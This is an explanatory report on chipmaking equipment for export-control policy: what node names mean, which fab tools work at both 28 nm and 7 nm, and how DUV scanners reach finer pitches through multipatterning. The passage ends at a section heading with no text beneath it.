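# Node-agnostic chipmaking tools and the line between mature and advanced fabs

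## How chips are made and what a node name means

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The industry classifies chips by node, the name of a generation of manufacturing process, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). Smaller numbers refer to newer processes, which fit more transistors, the switches a chip uses to process and store data, into the same area. Processes at 28 nm and older count as mature, or legacy, and still produce most of the chips in cars, appliances and factory equipment. The processors in new phones and AI data centres are made at advanced nodes.

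A node describes a manufacturing process, meaning the order of steps, the dimensions and the materials used to make a chip. Most of the machines used in one process could also be used in another, and these are usually called node-agnostic. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigated the equipment industry, describes them as "necessary for producing any level of sophistication of chip". The main exceptions are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners that print the finest patterns.

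This has become a policy problem because the United States and its allies try to keep China from making advanced chips while still selling it machines for mature ones. That policy depends on a fab's stated node, meaning the node it says it makes, but much of the equipment would look the same if the statement were false. The machines are also expensive, accounting for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a think-tank primer.

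### The production loop

Chipmaking repeats one loop of steps many times. To make a layer of wiring, a deposition machine first lays a thin insulating film over the whole wafer, typically by using heat or plasma to make gases react at the surface. A second machine, the track, coats the film with photoresist, a material that changes where light strikes it. The wafer then enters a lithography scanner, which is essentially a projector, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. Light passes through a mask that carries the layer's pattern, and optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The scanner then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, repeating until copies fill the wafer.

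Back in the track, a developer washes away part of the resist and leaves a stencil. An etcher then removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Most etchers use ionised gas; liquid etching is now used mainly in very old processes. Cleaning equipment strips off the resist and debris, another deposition step fills the new trenches with metal, and a polisher grinds the surplus flat. Inspection machines look for defects, and metrology machines measure whether the lines have the right width and position, before the next layer begins.

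The layers that form the transistors need two more operations. Ion implanters drive foreign atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties, and furnaces heat the wafer to modify the materials on it. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* lists packaging as the last step, which encloses the finished piece of silicon, called the die, in a housing.

A chip has dozens of layers. Fuller (2023) notes in a study of the US controls that making an advanced chip often takes hundreds of processing cycles. Newer nodes require more deposition and etching in particular, so a fab that moves to them needs more machines for those steps.

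Five companies hold an estimated 80–85% of the equipment market, by the House Select Committee on the CCP's count. The main machine types and their makers are:

- Lithography scanners: ASML of the Netherlands, with about 83% of the market; Canon and Nikon of Japan compete mostly at older nodes.
- Tracks, which coat and develop the resist: Tokyo Electron of Japan.
- Deposition machines: Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, and Tokyo Electron.
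- Etchers: Lam Research first, then Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials; the Chinese firms AMEC and NAURA sell mainly to mature fabs.
- Cleaning equipment: Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.
- Implanters, furnaces and polishers: Applied Materials, whose range covers most segments apart from lithography and tracks, among others.
- Inspection and metrology, together known as process control: KLA of the United States, with Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron as competitors.

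A fab depends on process control for yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, although process control does not alter the wafer itself.

### From measurement to label

The number in a node name used to be a physical measurement. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel Moore, traces it to gate length and metal half-pitch, which were about equal through the 1970s and 1980s. In a flat transistor, the gate sits over the gap between two terminals and turns the current between them on and off. A shorter gap suggested a faster switch. Metal half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation shrank both dimensions by about 30%, so a transistor needed about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and about twice as many fitted on a chip.

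The two dimensions diverged in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers shrank gates faster than wires to make chips faster. The 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. SemiWiki, an industry site, plotted the whole history for Intel and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Gate length matches the node name down to 500 nm, is shorter from there to 32 nm, and is longer once transistors change shape. Intel's 22 nm process of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who chairs the industry's technology roadmap, told Moore that the number "had by then absolutely no meaning".

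Node names are still used as product names. When TSMC improved its 16 nm process in 2016, it called the result "12nm", according to WikiChip. Different processes can also share a name, as with the four that TSMC sold as "28 nm". In *A review of TSMC 28nm Process Technology*, Dixon-Warren took apart chips from three of them and found metal gates in two and the older polysilicon gates in the third.

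To compare processes properly, engineers look at real dimensions. Three are especially useful: the spacing of the upright silicon fins that form newer transistors, of the gates, and of the closest wires. Each is a pitch, the full distance from one line to the next. The figures below come from company disclosures and from analysts. SemiWiki compared the disclosures for Intel's 14 nm and TSMC's 16 nm processes. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* lists the pitches that chip designers use in practice, which are slightly larger than those TSMC had announced at a conference. For 5 nm, Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* relies on microscope images of an Apple phone chip. The 28 nm wire spacing is the least reliable figure because it comes from a chip-design blog, Team VLSI.

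| Node name | Company | Fin pitch | Gate pitch | Smallest metal pitch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | TSMC | no fins | 117–120 nm | 90 nm | Dixon-Warren; Team VLSI |
| 16 nm | TSMC | 48 nm | 90 nm | 64 nm | SemiWiki |
| 14 nm | Intel | 42 nm | 70 nm | 52 nm | SemiWiki |
| 7 nm | TSMC | 30 nm | 57 nm | 40 nm | WikiChip Fuse |
| 5 nm | TSMC | 28 nm | 51 nm | 28 nm | Angstronomics |

No pitch in the table matches the name of its row. In the 5 nm process, for example, the fins and wires have a pitch of 28 nm. Under the old half-pitch definition, the five rows would be the 45, 32, 26, 20 and 14 nm nodes. EDACafe (2020) reported that the 2020 industry roadmap made a similar correction and put "5 nm" at 18 nm; the roadmap assumed a somewhat wider wire pitch than TSMC went on to use. From the first row to the last, the name shrinks by a factor of 5.6, the wire pitch by 3.2 and the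 gate pitch by a little over two.

Even these measurements vary by a few nanometres. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives 33 nm as the fin pitch usually listed for TSMC's 7 nm process and reports a measurement of 34 nm on its close successor, N6.

A single pitch can also mislead. The closest wires in N+3, a process from China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, are 32.5 nm apart. That is about 10% tighter than the 36 nm in current Intel processors on 18A, a process several generations newer by name. Yet N+3 only matches the transistor density of TSMC's N6, which Ahmad and Wagner class with the 7 nm generation. SMIC had published no roadmap giving N+3 a node number, so for months observers guessed at 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved 7 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established from a phone processor teardown that N+3 was a scaled-down version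 of SMIC's 7 nm process, and well short of other companies' 5 nm.

Density is a fairer yardstick, and the usual formula, which Mark Bohr of Intel promoted in 2017, needs only a few dimensions. It takes two common circuits, a small one (a NAND gate, with 4 transistors) and a large one (a scan flip-flop, with about 32), and weights them 60 to 40:

density = 0.6 × (4 ÷ area of the NAND gate) + 0.4 × (32 ÷ area of the flip-flop)

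In TSMC's 5 nm process, both circuits are 210 nm tall and the gate pitch is 51 nm. The NAND gate is three pitches wide, so it covers 3 × 51 × 210, or about 32,000 square nanometres. The flip-flop is nineteen pitches wide and covers about 203,000. The formula then gives 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre, about 1.5 times the roughly 91 million of TSMC's 7 nm process. TSMC had advertised about 1.8 times. According to Angstronomics, that figure came from a different test, in which TSMC compared layouts of a whole processor core.

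All these figures describe the tightest parts of a chip. According to WikiChip Fuse, the fins, the gates and the lowest five wiring layers in TSMC's 7 nm process are very dense. The next five wiring layers have a pitch of 76 nm, only a little finer than the closest wires of the 28 nm process, and the top two have a pitch of 720 nm. "Critical layers" are those near the limit of what the process can print. These layers need multipatterning, which builds one dense layer through repeated rounds of printing or of deposition and etching. The other layers need only a single exposure.

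### New transistors, same wafers

The transistor's structure changed between 28 nm and 16/14 nm. In a planar transistor, the channel, which is the current's path, lies flat in the surface of the wafer with the gate on top. As the gate gets shorter, it controls the channel less well, and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. TSMC's *Transistor Structure* calls this poor control a fundamental limit of planar designs. The company stayed with planar transistors until 2014, when its 16 nm process went into production with fins.

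In a fin transistor, or FinFET, the channel is a thin upright ridge of silicon. The gate wraps over the ridge's top and both sides, so it controls the current from three directions. The shape also saves room. A fin in TSMC's 7 nm process is 6 nm wide and 52 nm tall, so the gate covers 52 + 52 + 6 = 110 nm of silicon surface in a strip of wafer only 30 nm across. A planar transistor would need 110 nm of width for the same coverage.

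Fabs make fins with the same loop of steps they already used. They print lines, etch trenches between them, fill the trenches with insulator, then etch away some of the insulator so that the ridges stick out above it. Doing this precisely is the hard part. Taller and narrower fins perform better, but Ahmad and Wagner point out that fins made too tall and narrow become fragile and uneven, which lowers yield.

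Intel had switched to non-planar transistors earlier, in its 22 nm process of 2011, so the node number alone does not show which shape of transistor a company used. US export rules count logic chips as advanced if they are either made at 16/14 nm or below or built with non-planar transistors.

Fabs at 28 nm and at more advanced nodes use the same 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of the older 200 mm wafers and so yield far more chips for each pass through a machine. The House Select Committee on the CCP finds that 300 mm wafers are widely used from about 90 nm downward and exclusively used from 40 nm downward, and WikiChip lists the same size for 5 nm. The robot arms and wafer holders inside a machine generally fit only one diameter, so a machine from a 200 mm fab is of little use to an advanced line, while one from a 28 nm line already takes the right size of wafer.

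### Fab, line and company

The phrase "a 28 nm fab" blurs the distinction between a production line and a fab. A production line is a set of machines plus a tested recipe that turns out wafers of one process, or of a few closely related ones. A fab is the site, and it can hold several lines. Patel and Ahmad (2022) describe two phases at TSMC's Fab 21 in Arizona, the first planned for the 5 nm family and the second for the 3 nm family. A company may own many fabs and have no single node. Dixon-Warren notes that in 2011 TSMC was selling processes ranging from coarser than 500 nm down to 28 nm.

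The company whose brand is on a chip may not own a fab. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design chips and pay a foundry, such as TSMC or SMIC, to make them. Intel both designs and makes chips, so it is called an integrated device manufacturer.

A node belongs to a production line, but a company orders a new machine for a named fab, which leaves room for evasion. US restrictions kept SMIC from buying machines for 10 nm and below for its Shanghai fab, which makes fin transistors, but SMIC also has many older fabs. According to Fuller, it placed orders ostensibly for those older fabs, including some for equipment that could plausibly serve only the Shanghai site. In those cases the type of machine gave a licensing officer grounds for suspicion, but an order for a node-agnostic machine would not have.

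## Why deposition, etch and cleaning tools work across nodes

Most of the machines in a fab do not print patterns. Deposition and cleaning machines treat the whole wafer, and an etcher cuts wherever the resist leaves the film bare. The chip's dimensions come mainly from the pattern the scanner prints in the resist, so the same deposition, etch or cleaning machine can work on coarse or fine patterns if its results are even enough for the fine ones. If they are not, the fab can often upgrade part of the machine rather than replace it.

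### Platform, chamber and recipe

The industry calls a machine that treats wafers a process tool. Wafers arrive at a typical deposition or etch tool in a sealed box of 25. A robot arm carries them one at a time through an airlock into a central vacuum chamber, then into one of several process chambers attached to its sides. The frame, robot, airlocks and control software form the platform, which moves the wafers.

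The process chambers treat the wafers. Each chamber has gas inlets, a pump, a holder that grips the wafer and controls its temperature, and usually a power supply that ionises the gas, turning it into plasma. The rings, liners and shields around the wafer wear out, so technicians replace them as a set, called a parts kit.

A recipe is a file that sets the gases, pressure, power, temperature and time for each step. A plasma chamber uses silane (a gas that contains silicon) and nitrous oxide to coat the wafer in silicon oxide. The same type of chamber can use ammonia instead of nitrous oxide to deposit silicon nitride, a harder film with different uses. A longer run makes either film thicker.

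Other changes need new hardware, but seldom a new machine. A differently shaped ring changes the plasma near the wafer's edge so that the outermost chips etch at the same rate as those in the middle. Replacing a whole chamber can give the tool a new function. Applied Materials' *Form 10-K* (2023), the annual report of the largest US toolmaker, lists the Centura platform under crystal growth, oxidation, chemical deposition and etching, and the Producer platform under chemical deposition, etching and selective removal. The company also sells upgrades and remanufactured older machines. Some of its systems combine several processes and measuring instruments in a single machine.

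A shared product name is weak evidence by itself that the same tool works across nodes, because toolmakers keep a platform's name for many years while redesigning what is inside. Whether one machine can serve both 28 nm and 7 nm production depends on the requirements of each process step.

### From 28 nm to 7 nm, tool by tool

Most of the added difficulty comes from two changes in the chip's dimensions. The pitch of the most closely spaced wires in TSMC's processes shrinks from 90 nm to 40 nm, which narrows the trench for each wire from 45 nm to 20 nm if half the pitch is wire and half is gap. The transistors also change from flat to fin-shaped, and at the 7 nm node the fins are 6 nm wide, 52 nm tall and 24 nm apart.

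#### Deposition

Physical vapour deposition (PVD) knocks atoms off a block of metal so that they land on the wafer. Fabs use it to line wiring trenches before filling them with copper, which would otherwise leak into the insulator. If the lining is 3 nm thick on each wall, copper fills 87% of the width of a 45 nm trench at the 28 nm node, but only 70% of a 20 nm trench at the 7 nm node. The finer process therefore needs a thinner, even lining, but the metal atoms tend to pile up at the mouth of a narrow trench. Toolmakers sell chambers that steer the metal downward more precisely and others that build the lining from gas. A fab can fit either type to a suitable existing platform.

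Chemical vapour deposition (CVD), in which gases react on the wafer's surface, changes less from node to node. The lower wiring layers in every version of TSMC's 28 nm process that TechInsights compared seemed to contain a type of insulator that reduces electrical interference between neighbouring wires. Advanced processes use the same family of insulating films.

Epitaxy, which grows new crystal on the silicon, was also in use by 28 nm. In two of its 28 nm processes, TSMC etched cavities into the silicon and filled them with silicon-germanium, according to TechInsights. The filling squeezes the channel next to it, which lets current flow faster. In a 7 nm process, the same type of machine uses the same method to grow crystal on the ends of the fins, although the shapes are smaller and the recipe is harder to control.

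Atomic layer deposition (ALD) is the most precise deposition method. The first gas sticks to every exposed surface in a single layer and stops when no free surface remains. The chamber flushes out the surplus, and a second gas reacts with that layer to form the film. Each cycle adds roughly 0.1 nm, so 20 cycles make a film of about 2 nm. Fabs that make 28 nm chips with metal gates already use ALD for the thin insulator beneath the gate. In the fin transistors of a 7 nm chip, that insulator has to cover the top and both sides of the fin equally, and ALD suits this because it coats all surfaces alike. A machine bought for metal-gate 28 nm chips can therefore often do the same job at 7 nm after changes to its gas delivery and recipe.

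#### Plasma etch

An etcher uses an electric field to pull ions straight down onto the wafer. One power supply mainly controls how many ions there are, another controls how hard they strike, and the choice of gas determines which materials react.

Planar chips need trenches in the silicon to isolate transistors from each other, so a 28 nm fab already owns silicon etchers of the general type that cut fins. The shape of the cut changes at newer nodes as fins get taller and closer together. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2014), a set of investor presentations, shows that between the company's first two generations of fins, at 22 nm and 14 nm, the pitch fell from 60 to 42 nm while the height rose from 34 to 42 nm. The ratio of height to pitch therefore rose from about 0.6 to 1.0, and it is about 1.7 in TSMC's 7 nm process.

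Tolerances also shrink with feature size. An error of 1 nm is about 2% of the width of a 45 nm trench, but about 14% of the width of a 7 nm fin. An older etcher may cut fins well in the centre of the wafer but poorly near the edge, which lowers yield. Fabs usually address this with a power supply that switches the plasma on and off thousands of times a second, a wafer holder with many separately heated zones, and better edge rings. Some older chambers can be fitted with these parts; otherwise the fab has to buy a new chamber.

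An advanced fab also needs more etchers. According to Fuller, the etching market doubled as logic moved from 16/14 nm to 5 nm and flash memory went from 64 to 192 layers. Multipatterning accounts for part of the increase in etching for logic. A mature fab converting to advanced production could therefore have the right type of etcher but too few of them.

#### Wet cleaning

Most wet cleaners spin the wafer while nozzles spray it with chemicals and very pure water, then dry it. The chemicals have to remove particles and residue without dissolving the chip. Losing half a nanometre from each side of a 6 nm fin matters far more than losing half a nanometre from the flat surface of a planar transistor.

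Drying is the bigger mechanical problem. Water trapped between two fins pulls them together as it evaporates. For a liquid that wets the walls fully, the pressure is:

pressure = 2 × surface tension ÷ width of the gap

Water has a surface tension of about 0.072 newtons per metre, so the formula gives a pressure of 6 million pascals in a 24 nm gap, or about 60 times atmospheric pressure. This can bend slender fins until they touch. Replacing the water with isopropyl alcohol before drying cuts the pressure by about two-thirds, because the alcohol's surface tension is much lower. Many cleaning tools already dry wafers this way, and others need an extra module. The spinning, spraying and wafer handling stay much the same.

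#### Ion implantation

An implanter's recipe sets the energy, dose and angle of the ions. On a planar chip the ions hit a flat surface, but on a fin chip they have to reach the sides of the fins, which are tall ridges, and neighboring fins can block them. If the fins are 52 nm tall and 24 nm apart, a beam tilted more than about 25 degrees from vertical cannot reach the foot of a fin.

The beam also damages the crystal. When a furnace or lamp heats the wafer, the damaged part of a flat surface can regrow using the intact silicon below as a template, but a thin fin may have too little intact crystal left. Heating the wafer during implantation reduces the damage, so the main addition for fins is a heated wafer holder. Epitaxy can also replace some implants by adding the foreign atoms as the crystal grows. Many other implants cover wide areas and need no special hardware at either node.

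#### Polishing

A polisher flattens the wafer by pressing it face down against a rotating pad, with a slurry of abrasive particles and chemicals between them. Scanners can focus only within a shallow range of heights, so patterns print badly on a bumpy wafer. Applied Materials gives more accurate patterning as a main reason for polishing.

At 28 nm, fabs already polish copper wires and, in metal-gate processes, the gates. At 7 nm, they polish more often and to tighter limits, since removing a few extra nanometres from a short gate can ruin the transistor. Most of the difference is in the pads, slurries and recipes, which a fab can change on any polisher. For the tightest steps, the fab also needs a polishing head that presses with different force on different rings of the wafer, and sensors that detect when to stop.

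#### Inspection and metrology

A single model is least likely to suit both nodes in process control. Metrology machines that measure line width with an electron beam can work at both, although 7 nm requires finer resolution and more measurements. Optical inspection has a harder physical limit, because a particle much smaller than the wavelength of light scatters light in proportion to the sixth power of its diameter. A particle just wide enough to bridge the gap between two wires is 45 nm wide at the 28 nm node and 20 nm wide at the 7 nm node, so the smaller one scatters about 1/130 as much light (2.25⁶ ≈ 130). A machine that easily finds the defects that ruin 28 nm chips may therefore miss many of those that ruin 7 nm chips.

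The fab could still run the 7 nm process with such a machine. Its engineers would have more trouble finding out why chips failed, and yield would improve more slowly.

### Layers that stay coarse

Much of an advanced chip is far less demanding to make than its hardest layers. In TSMC's 7 nm process, only the lowest five of the twelve wiring layers are very dense. The wires in the top two are about 360 nm wide, a size that chipmakers could already print in the mid-1990s.

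The lowest wiring layers connect neighbouring transistors, so their wires have to match the transistors' spacing. The top layers distribute power and carry signals across the chip. Their wires are wide and thick because shrinking them would increase their resistance and make the chip worse.

Ordinary tools are sufficient for the top wiring layers. A particle would have to be about 360 nm across to bridge two of the top wires, 18 times as wide as one that would bridge the most closely spaced wires on the chip. A 3 nm lining takes up under 2% of the trench.

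Chipmakers have long assigned tools according to what each layer needs. Intel's *News Fact Sheet* on its 32 nm process says the company was using immersion lithography for the first time, "on critical layers". Immersion scanners, which have water between the lens and the wafer, were then Intel's finest printing tools. Its chips had nine layers of copper wiring, and the less demanding layers did not need immersion.

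Etching also has critical and non-critical steps, and Fuller says a less capable machine does no harm in the non-critical ones. He reports that China's AMEC offers etchers for non-critical steps at 5 nm. Even at 28 nm, AMEC's etchers don't cover the most critical steps. A toolmaker can therefore supply some of the tools in a 5 nm fab before it can supply them for every step in a 28 nm fab.

### How many tools chipmakers carry over

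Chipmakers save money when they reuse machines, so their statements to investors are the best public evidence of how much equipment different nodes share. The statements cover different pairs of nodes, and only some include a percentage.

Intel's *Q1 FY2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013) gives an early example of equipment reuse across nodes. Finance chief Stacy Smith explained that demand had weakened and that Intel was taking spare capacity on older processes offline to reuse the equipment and space for 14 nm. This let Intel cut its planned capital spending for the year by $1 billion, to $12 billion. Smith did not name the older processes, but Intel's newest was then 22 nm, so some of the machines probably came from 32 nm or older lines, which made planar transistors.

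TSMC made a similar change two years later, from 20 nm to 16 nm. Customers were moving to the newer process sooner than expected, so the company converted more of its 20 nm tools, according to TSMC's *Q1 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015). Finance chief Lora Ho said that converting a line costs less than adding capacity, and gave two reasons for a $1 billion cut in planned spending: the extra conversions and more efficient use of capital. The 16 nm process kept "essentially the same metal stack" as the 20 nm one, according to an interview carried by DVHardware, so the wiring hardly changed while the transistors went from planar to fins.

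This conversion is especially relevant to export policy because it crossed what is now the US legal threshold for advanced logic. A commercial chipmaker reused many of its existing tools for the conversion to save money.

More than 95% of the tools for TSMC's 7 nm process were compatible with those for its 10 nm process, according to the company's *Market/Business Summary* for 2016, which gave this as a reason to expect yield to rise quickly. The two processes were unusually close. TSMC had planned both around multipatterning, without EUV, so it did not have to change its main type of scanner.

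The latest figure covers larger changes in the manufacturing process. On a July 2025 earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that TSMC's 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm processes had about 85–90% of their tools in common (TSMC, 2025). TSMC began using EUV heavily at 5 nm and replaced fins with stacked sheets of silicon at 2 nm, but most of the other equipment remained usable through both changes. Wei added that TSMC was using 7 nm capacity to ease a shortage at 5 nm and was converting 5 nm capacity to 3 nm. The practice continued in 2026, when Wei discussed moving more 5 nm capacity to 3 nm.

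Wei called conversion "not free", and a year earlier, on its second-quarter 2024 earnings call, TSMC had listed the cost of converting tools from 5 nm to 3 nm among the factors holding back its profit margin.

TSMC did not define "common" or "compatible" when it gave these percentages, and either word could include a machine that needs new chambers. It also did not say whether it was counting machines or their value. IAPS gives prices from $5–10 million for some tools to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner, so one such scanner can cost about as much as 40 to 80 of the cheaper tools. A line could therefore share 90% of its tools by number but a much smaller percentage by value.

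Large-scale sharing of tools between nodes is well established, but neither company's figures compare 28 nm directly with 7 nm, the comparison that matters most for policy. The share of a 28 nm fab's tools that would still be usable at 7 nm can therefore only be estimated roughly. If 85–90% of the tools carried over at each of the four steps (28 to 20, 16, 10 and 7 nm), and every machine was equally likely to be replaced each time, the share would be 52–66% (0.85⁴ to 0.90⁴). The true share could well be higher, since successive nodes tend to replace the same types of machine, particularly scanners and inspection tools. It could also be lower if fewer tools carried over at the early steps than at the later ones.

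### Tools that only advanced fabs need

Some tools have no normal use in a 28 nm logic fab. This distinction matters legally. When the United States put SMIC on its Entity List in 2020, it applied the strictest treatment to items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Few tools outside lithography fit that description.

An advanced fab can depend on a tool that mature fabs also use. Fuller reports that US officials counted eleven pieces of equipment that advanced fabs could not do without and that only American companies made. That count measures dependence on American suppliers, and mature fabs may also use some of those machines every day.

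The clearest example of a specialised tool is one used to make stacked transistors, which TSMC introduced at 2 nm. To make them, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts the stack into ridges, and then removes the silicon-germanium from between the silicon layers. This leaves thin silicon sheets, held at their ends, with gaps of roughly 10 nm between them.

An ordinary plasma etcher cannot empty those gaps, because its ions travel straight down and the silicon-germanium lies underneath a silicon sheet. The fab needs a selective etch, in which reactive gas spreads sideways and removes silicon-germanium much faster than silicon. The machine has to keep most ions away from the wafer, since they would damage the exposed sheets. It also has to control the chemistry closely enough to empty every gap without thinning the silicon.

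ALD then has to coat the inside of the same gaps. If the gate insulator is 2 nm thick on each facing surface, 6 nm of a 10 nm gap remains for the metal gate. Both gases have to reach the middle of the gap in every cycle, and the chamber has to flush each one out before the next arrives, or the film will grow unevenly. Films that need plasma are harder to deposit evenly because the reactive particles tend to be used up near the opening. In 2026, Applied Materials introduced a silicon nitride ALD system that uses microwave plasma to coat difficult three-dimensional structures evenly.

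Modern flash memory stacks its cells vertically, so the fab has to etch narrow holes down through all the layers. If the layers repeat about every 50 nm, a 192-layer stack is nearly 10,000 nm high, and a hole 100 nm wide would be almost 100 times as deep as it is wide. It is hard to get fresh gas to the bottom of such a hole and waste out of it, and stray ions hollow out the walls on their way down.

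Cryogenic etching cools the wafer to well below 0 °C. The cold helps the etching chemicals stick to the surface at the bottom of the hole, where the ions strike, and slows unwanted reactions on the walls, so the hole deepens faster and stays straighter. The tool needs a deeply chilled wafer holder that can remove the heat from very powerful ion bombardment. A memory maker without such a tool can build the stack in two or more sections and etch each separately, but this adds steps and the holes must line up.

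Flash memory also needs a selective etch to separate the metal lines that control each layer of cells. Applied Materials has a new system that does this by removing molybdenum. The company sells it under the Producer name, which it also uses for chemical deposition tools. The chamber and chemistry of such a tool are specialised, but the platform belongs to a much older family.

The last group of tools does the finest inspection. Defects buried beneath several layers are hard to see with light, so advanced fabs also use electron beams, which resolve much smaller features but scan slowly. Futurum's *Applied Materials Q4 FY 2025 Results Emphasize AI-Focused Mix* describes a machine for finding buried defects in three-dimensional structures, with 50% better resolution and ten times the imaging speed. Experience adds to the leading suppliers' advantage. According to Fuller, KLA uses data from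 advanced fabs that use its machines to make its measurements more precise.

These tools become necessary at different nodes. Transistors at 7 nm and 5 nm have fins rather than stacked sheets, so a fab can make them without the selective etch and ALD systems designed for sheets. Fabs use cryogenic etching for memory. Of the four, only the finest inspection tools have a large effect on 7 nm logic, mainly by raising yield.

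The table sorts tools by physical use. "Shared" means a machine from a 28 nm line can normally do the same job in a 7 nm fab with a new recipe or ordinary replacement parts. "Advanced only" means a 28 nm logic fab would have no normal production use for the machine.

| Tool type | Group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic furnaces | Shared | Heat treats the whole wafer, whatever the pattern |
| CVD for common insulating films | Shared | Similar films at both nodes |
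| Implanters for wide areas | Shared | Recipe sets energy, dose and angle |
| Etchers, PVD and cleaners for upper wiring | Shared | Wires remain wide |
| Polishers for less demanding layers | Shared | Pads and slurries are replaceable |
| Etchers for fins and the finest wires | Shared after upgrade | Better plasma and temperature control |
| PVD for the finest wires | Shared after upgrade | New chamber for thinner, more even linings |
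| Epitaxy and ALD for fin transistors | Shared after upgrade | Closer control over three-dimensional shapes |
| Wet cleaners for fins | Shared after upgrade | Gentler chemistry and drying |
| Implanters for fins | Shared after upgrade | Heated wafer holder |
| Polishers for short metal gates | Shared after upgrade | Finer pressure control and stopping sensors |
| Line-width metrology | Shared after upgrade | Higher resolution; some fabs buy a new model |
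| Selective etch for stacked transistors | Advanced only | Removes material from beneath silicon sheets |
| ALD for stacked transistors | Advanced only | Coats the inside of gaps about 10 nm high |
| Cryogenic etch | Advanced only | Cuts very deep, narrow holes in flash memory |
| Finest optical and electron-beam inspection | Advanced only | Finds defects too small or too deeply buried for older machines |

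## How DUV scanners print features for 7 nm and 5 nm chips

Chipmakers use the same deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners at 28 nm and 7 nm, even though the scanner sets the spacing that every other machine works to. These scanners cannot print the most closely spaced lines of a 7 nm chip in one exposure, so fabs use multipatterning. They print a coarser pattern, then add lines in between, either with a second mask or by growing films on the sides of the first lines.

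### What a single exposure can print

A short formula gives the finest lines that a scanner can print at once:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is the width of one line when the lines and the gaps between them are equally wide. Wavelength refers to the scanner's light. Numerical aperture, or NA, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. It equals the sine of the angle between the center and the edge of the cone, multiplied by the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer. k1 covers everything else in the process. Engineers lower it with better resists, masks and lighting, but it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

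That floor comes from diffraction. Closely spaced lines on a mask split the light into several beams, which spread further apart as the lines get closer together. At least two beams have to pass through the lens, because their interference forms the lines on the wafer. A single beam would light the wafer evenly and print no pattern. The smallest pitch is achieved by tilting the light so that one beam enters at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge. That pitch is the wavelength divided by twice the NA, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.25.

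An immersion DUV scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has an NA of 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 40 nm, so the pitch is 80 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, the product page for a widely used model, gives the same half-pitch for lighting from four sides, which suits lines in two directions. Lighting from two sides reduces the half-pitch to 38 nm and the pitch to 76 nm, but only for lines that run in one direction. The physical limit is a pitch of about 71 nm.

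The NA of 1.35 depends on the water between the lens and the wafer. In air, the NA cannot exceed 1, and the best dry lenses reach 0.93. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at 193 nm, so a cone of light of about the same width gives an NA of 1.35. EUV scanners instead use a shorter wavelength, 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so they work in a vacuum and use mirrors. The standard models have an NA of 0.33.

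| Scanner type | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.28 | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV, 248 nm | 248 nm | 0.80 | 87 nm | 174 nm |
| Dry DUV, 193 nm | 193 nm | 0.93 | 58 nm | 116 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 40 nm | 80 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 11.5 nm | 23 nm |

The EUV row overstates what the machine can do in practice. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nm, so the same dose contains far fewer photons, and their random arrival leaves some lines broken and others touching. Single exposures become difficult below a half-pitch of about 16 nm, which is a k1 of roughly 0.4. That half-pitch is still less than half the smallest that immersion can print in a single exposure.

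The same arithmetic explains why mature fabs own immersion scanners. The closest wires in TSMC's 28 nm process have a pitch of 90 nm. A dry 193 nm scanner cannot print them in one exposure because its minimum pitch is about 104 nm, but an immersion scanner can do so comfortably. A 28 nm fab therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to buy one. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* describes a current immersion model as a machine for "mid-critical" layers at both advanced and mature nodes.

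### Printing a layer twice

The most direct way past the limit is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). If a fab wants wires at a 40 nm pitch, software assigns every other wire to a second mask, so the wires on each mask have an 80 nm pitch.

The fab covers the wafer with a hard mask, a film that withstands etching better than resist does. It adds resist, prints the first set of wires, etches their shapes into the hard mask and strips the resist. Then it coats the wafer with fresh resist and uses the second mask to print wires midway between the first ones. A second etch adds these to the hard mask, which now has openings every 40 nm. One more etch copies all the openings into the insulator below.

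The openings also have to be narrow enough for the finished wires, which should be 20 nm wide with 20 nm between them. An exposure at an 80 nm pitch naturally gives lines about 40 nm wide, so the fab usually prints the openings too wide and then narrows them with chemical treatment or an extra film.

LELE can print bends and irregular shapes, but the fab must first divide the shapes between the masks. This is a map-colouring problem in which each mask is a colour, and any two shapes too close to print together need different colours. Four contact holes at the corners of a small square, each too close to the other three, need four masks. *Layout Decomposition for Quadruple Patterning Lithography and Beyond* (2014) shows a common conflict that takes a fourth mask to resolve.

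Software sometimes splits a single shape between two masks so that the halves overlap where they meet. This joint, called a stitch, can reduce the number of masks needed, but a small misalignment weakens it. Adding a mask lets designers avoid some stitches but requires another pass through the scanner.

### Multiplying lines with films

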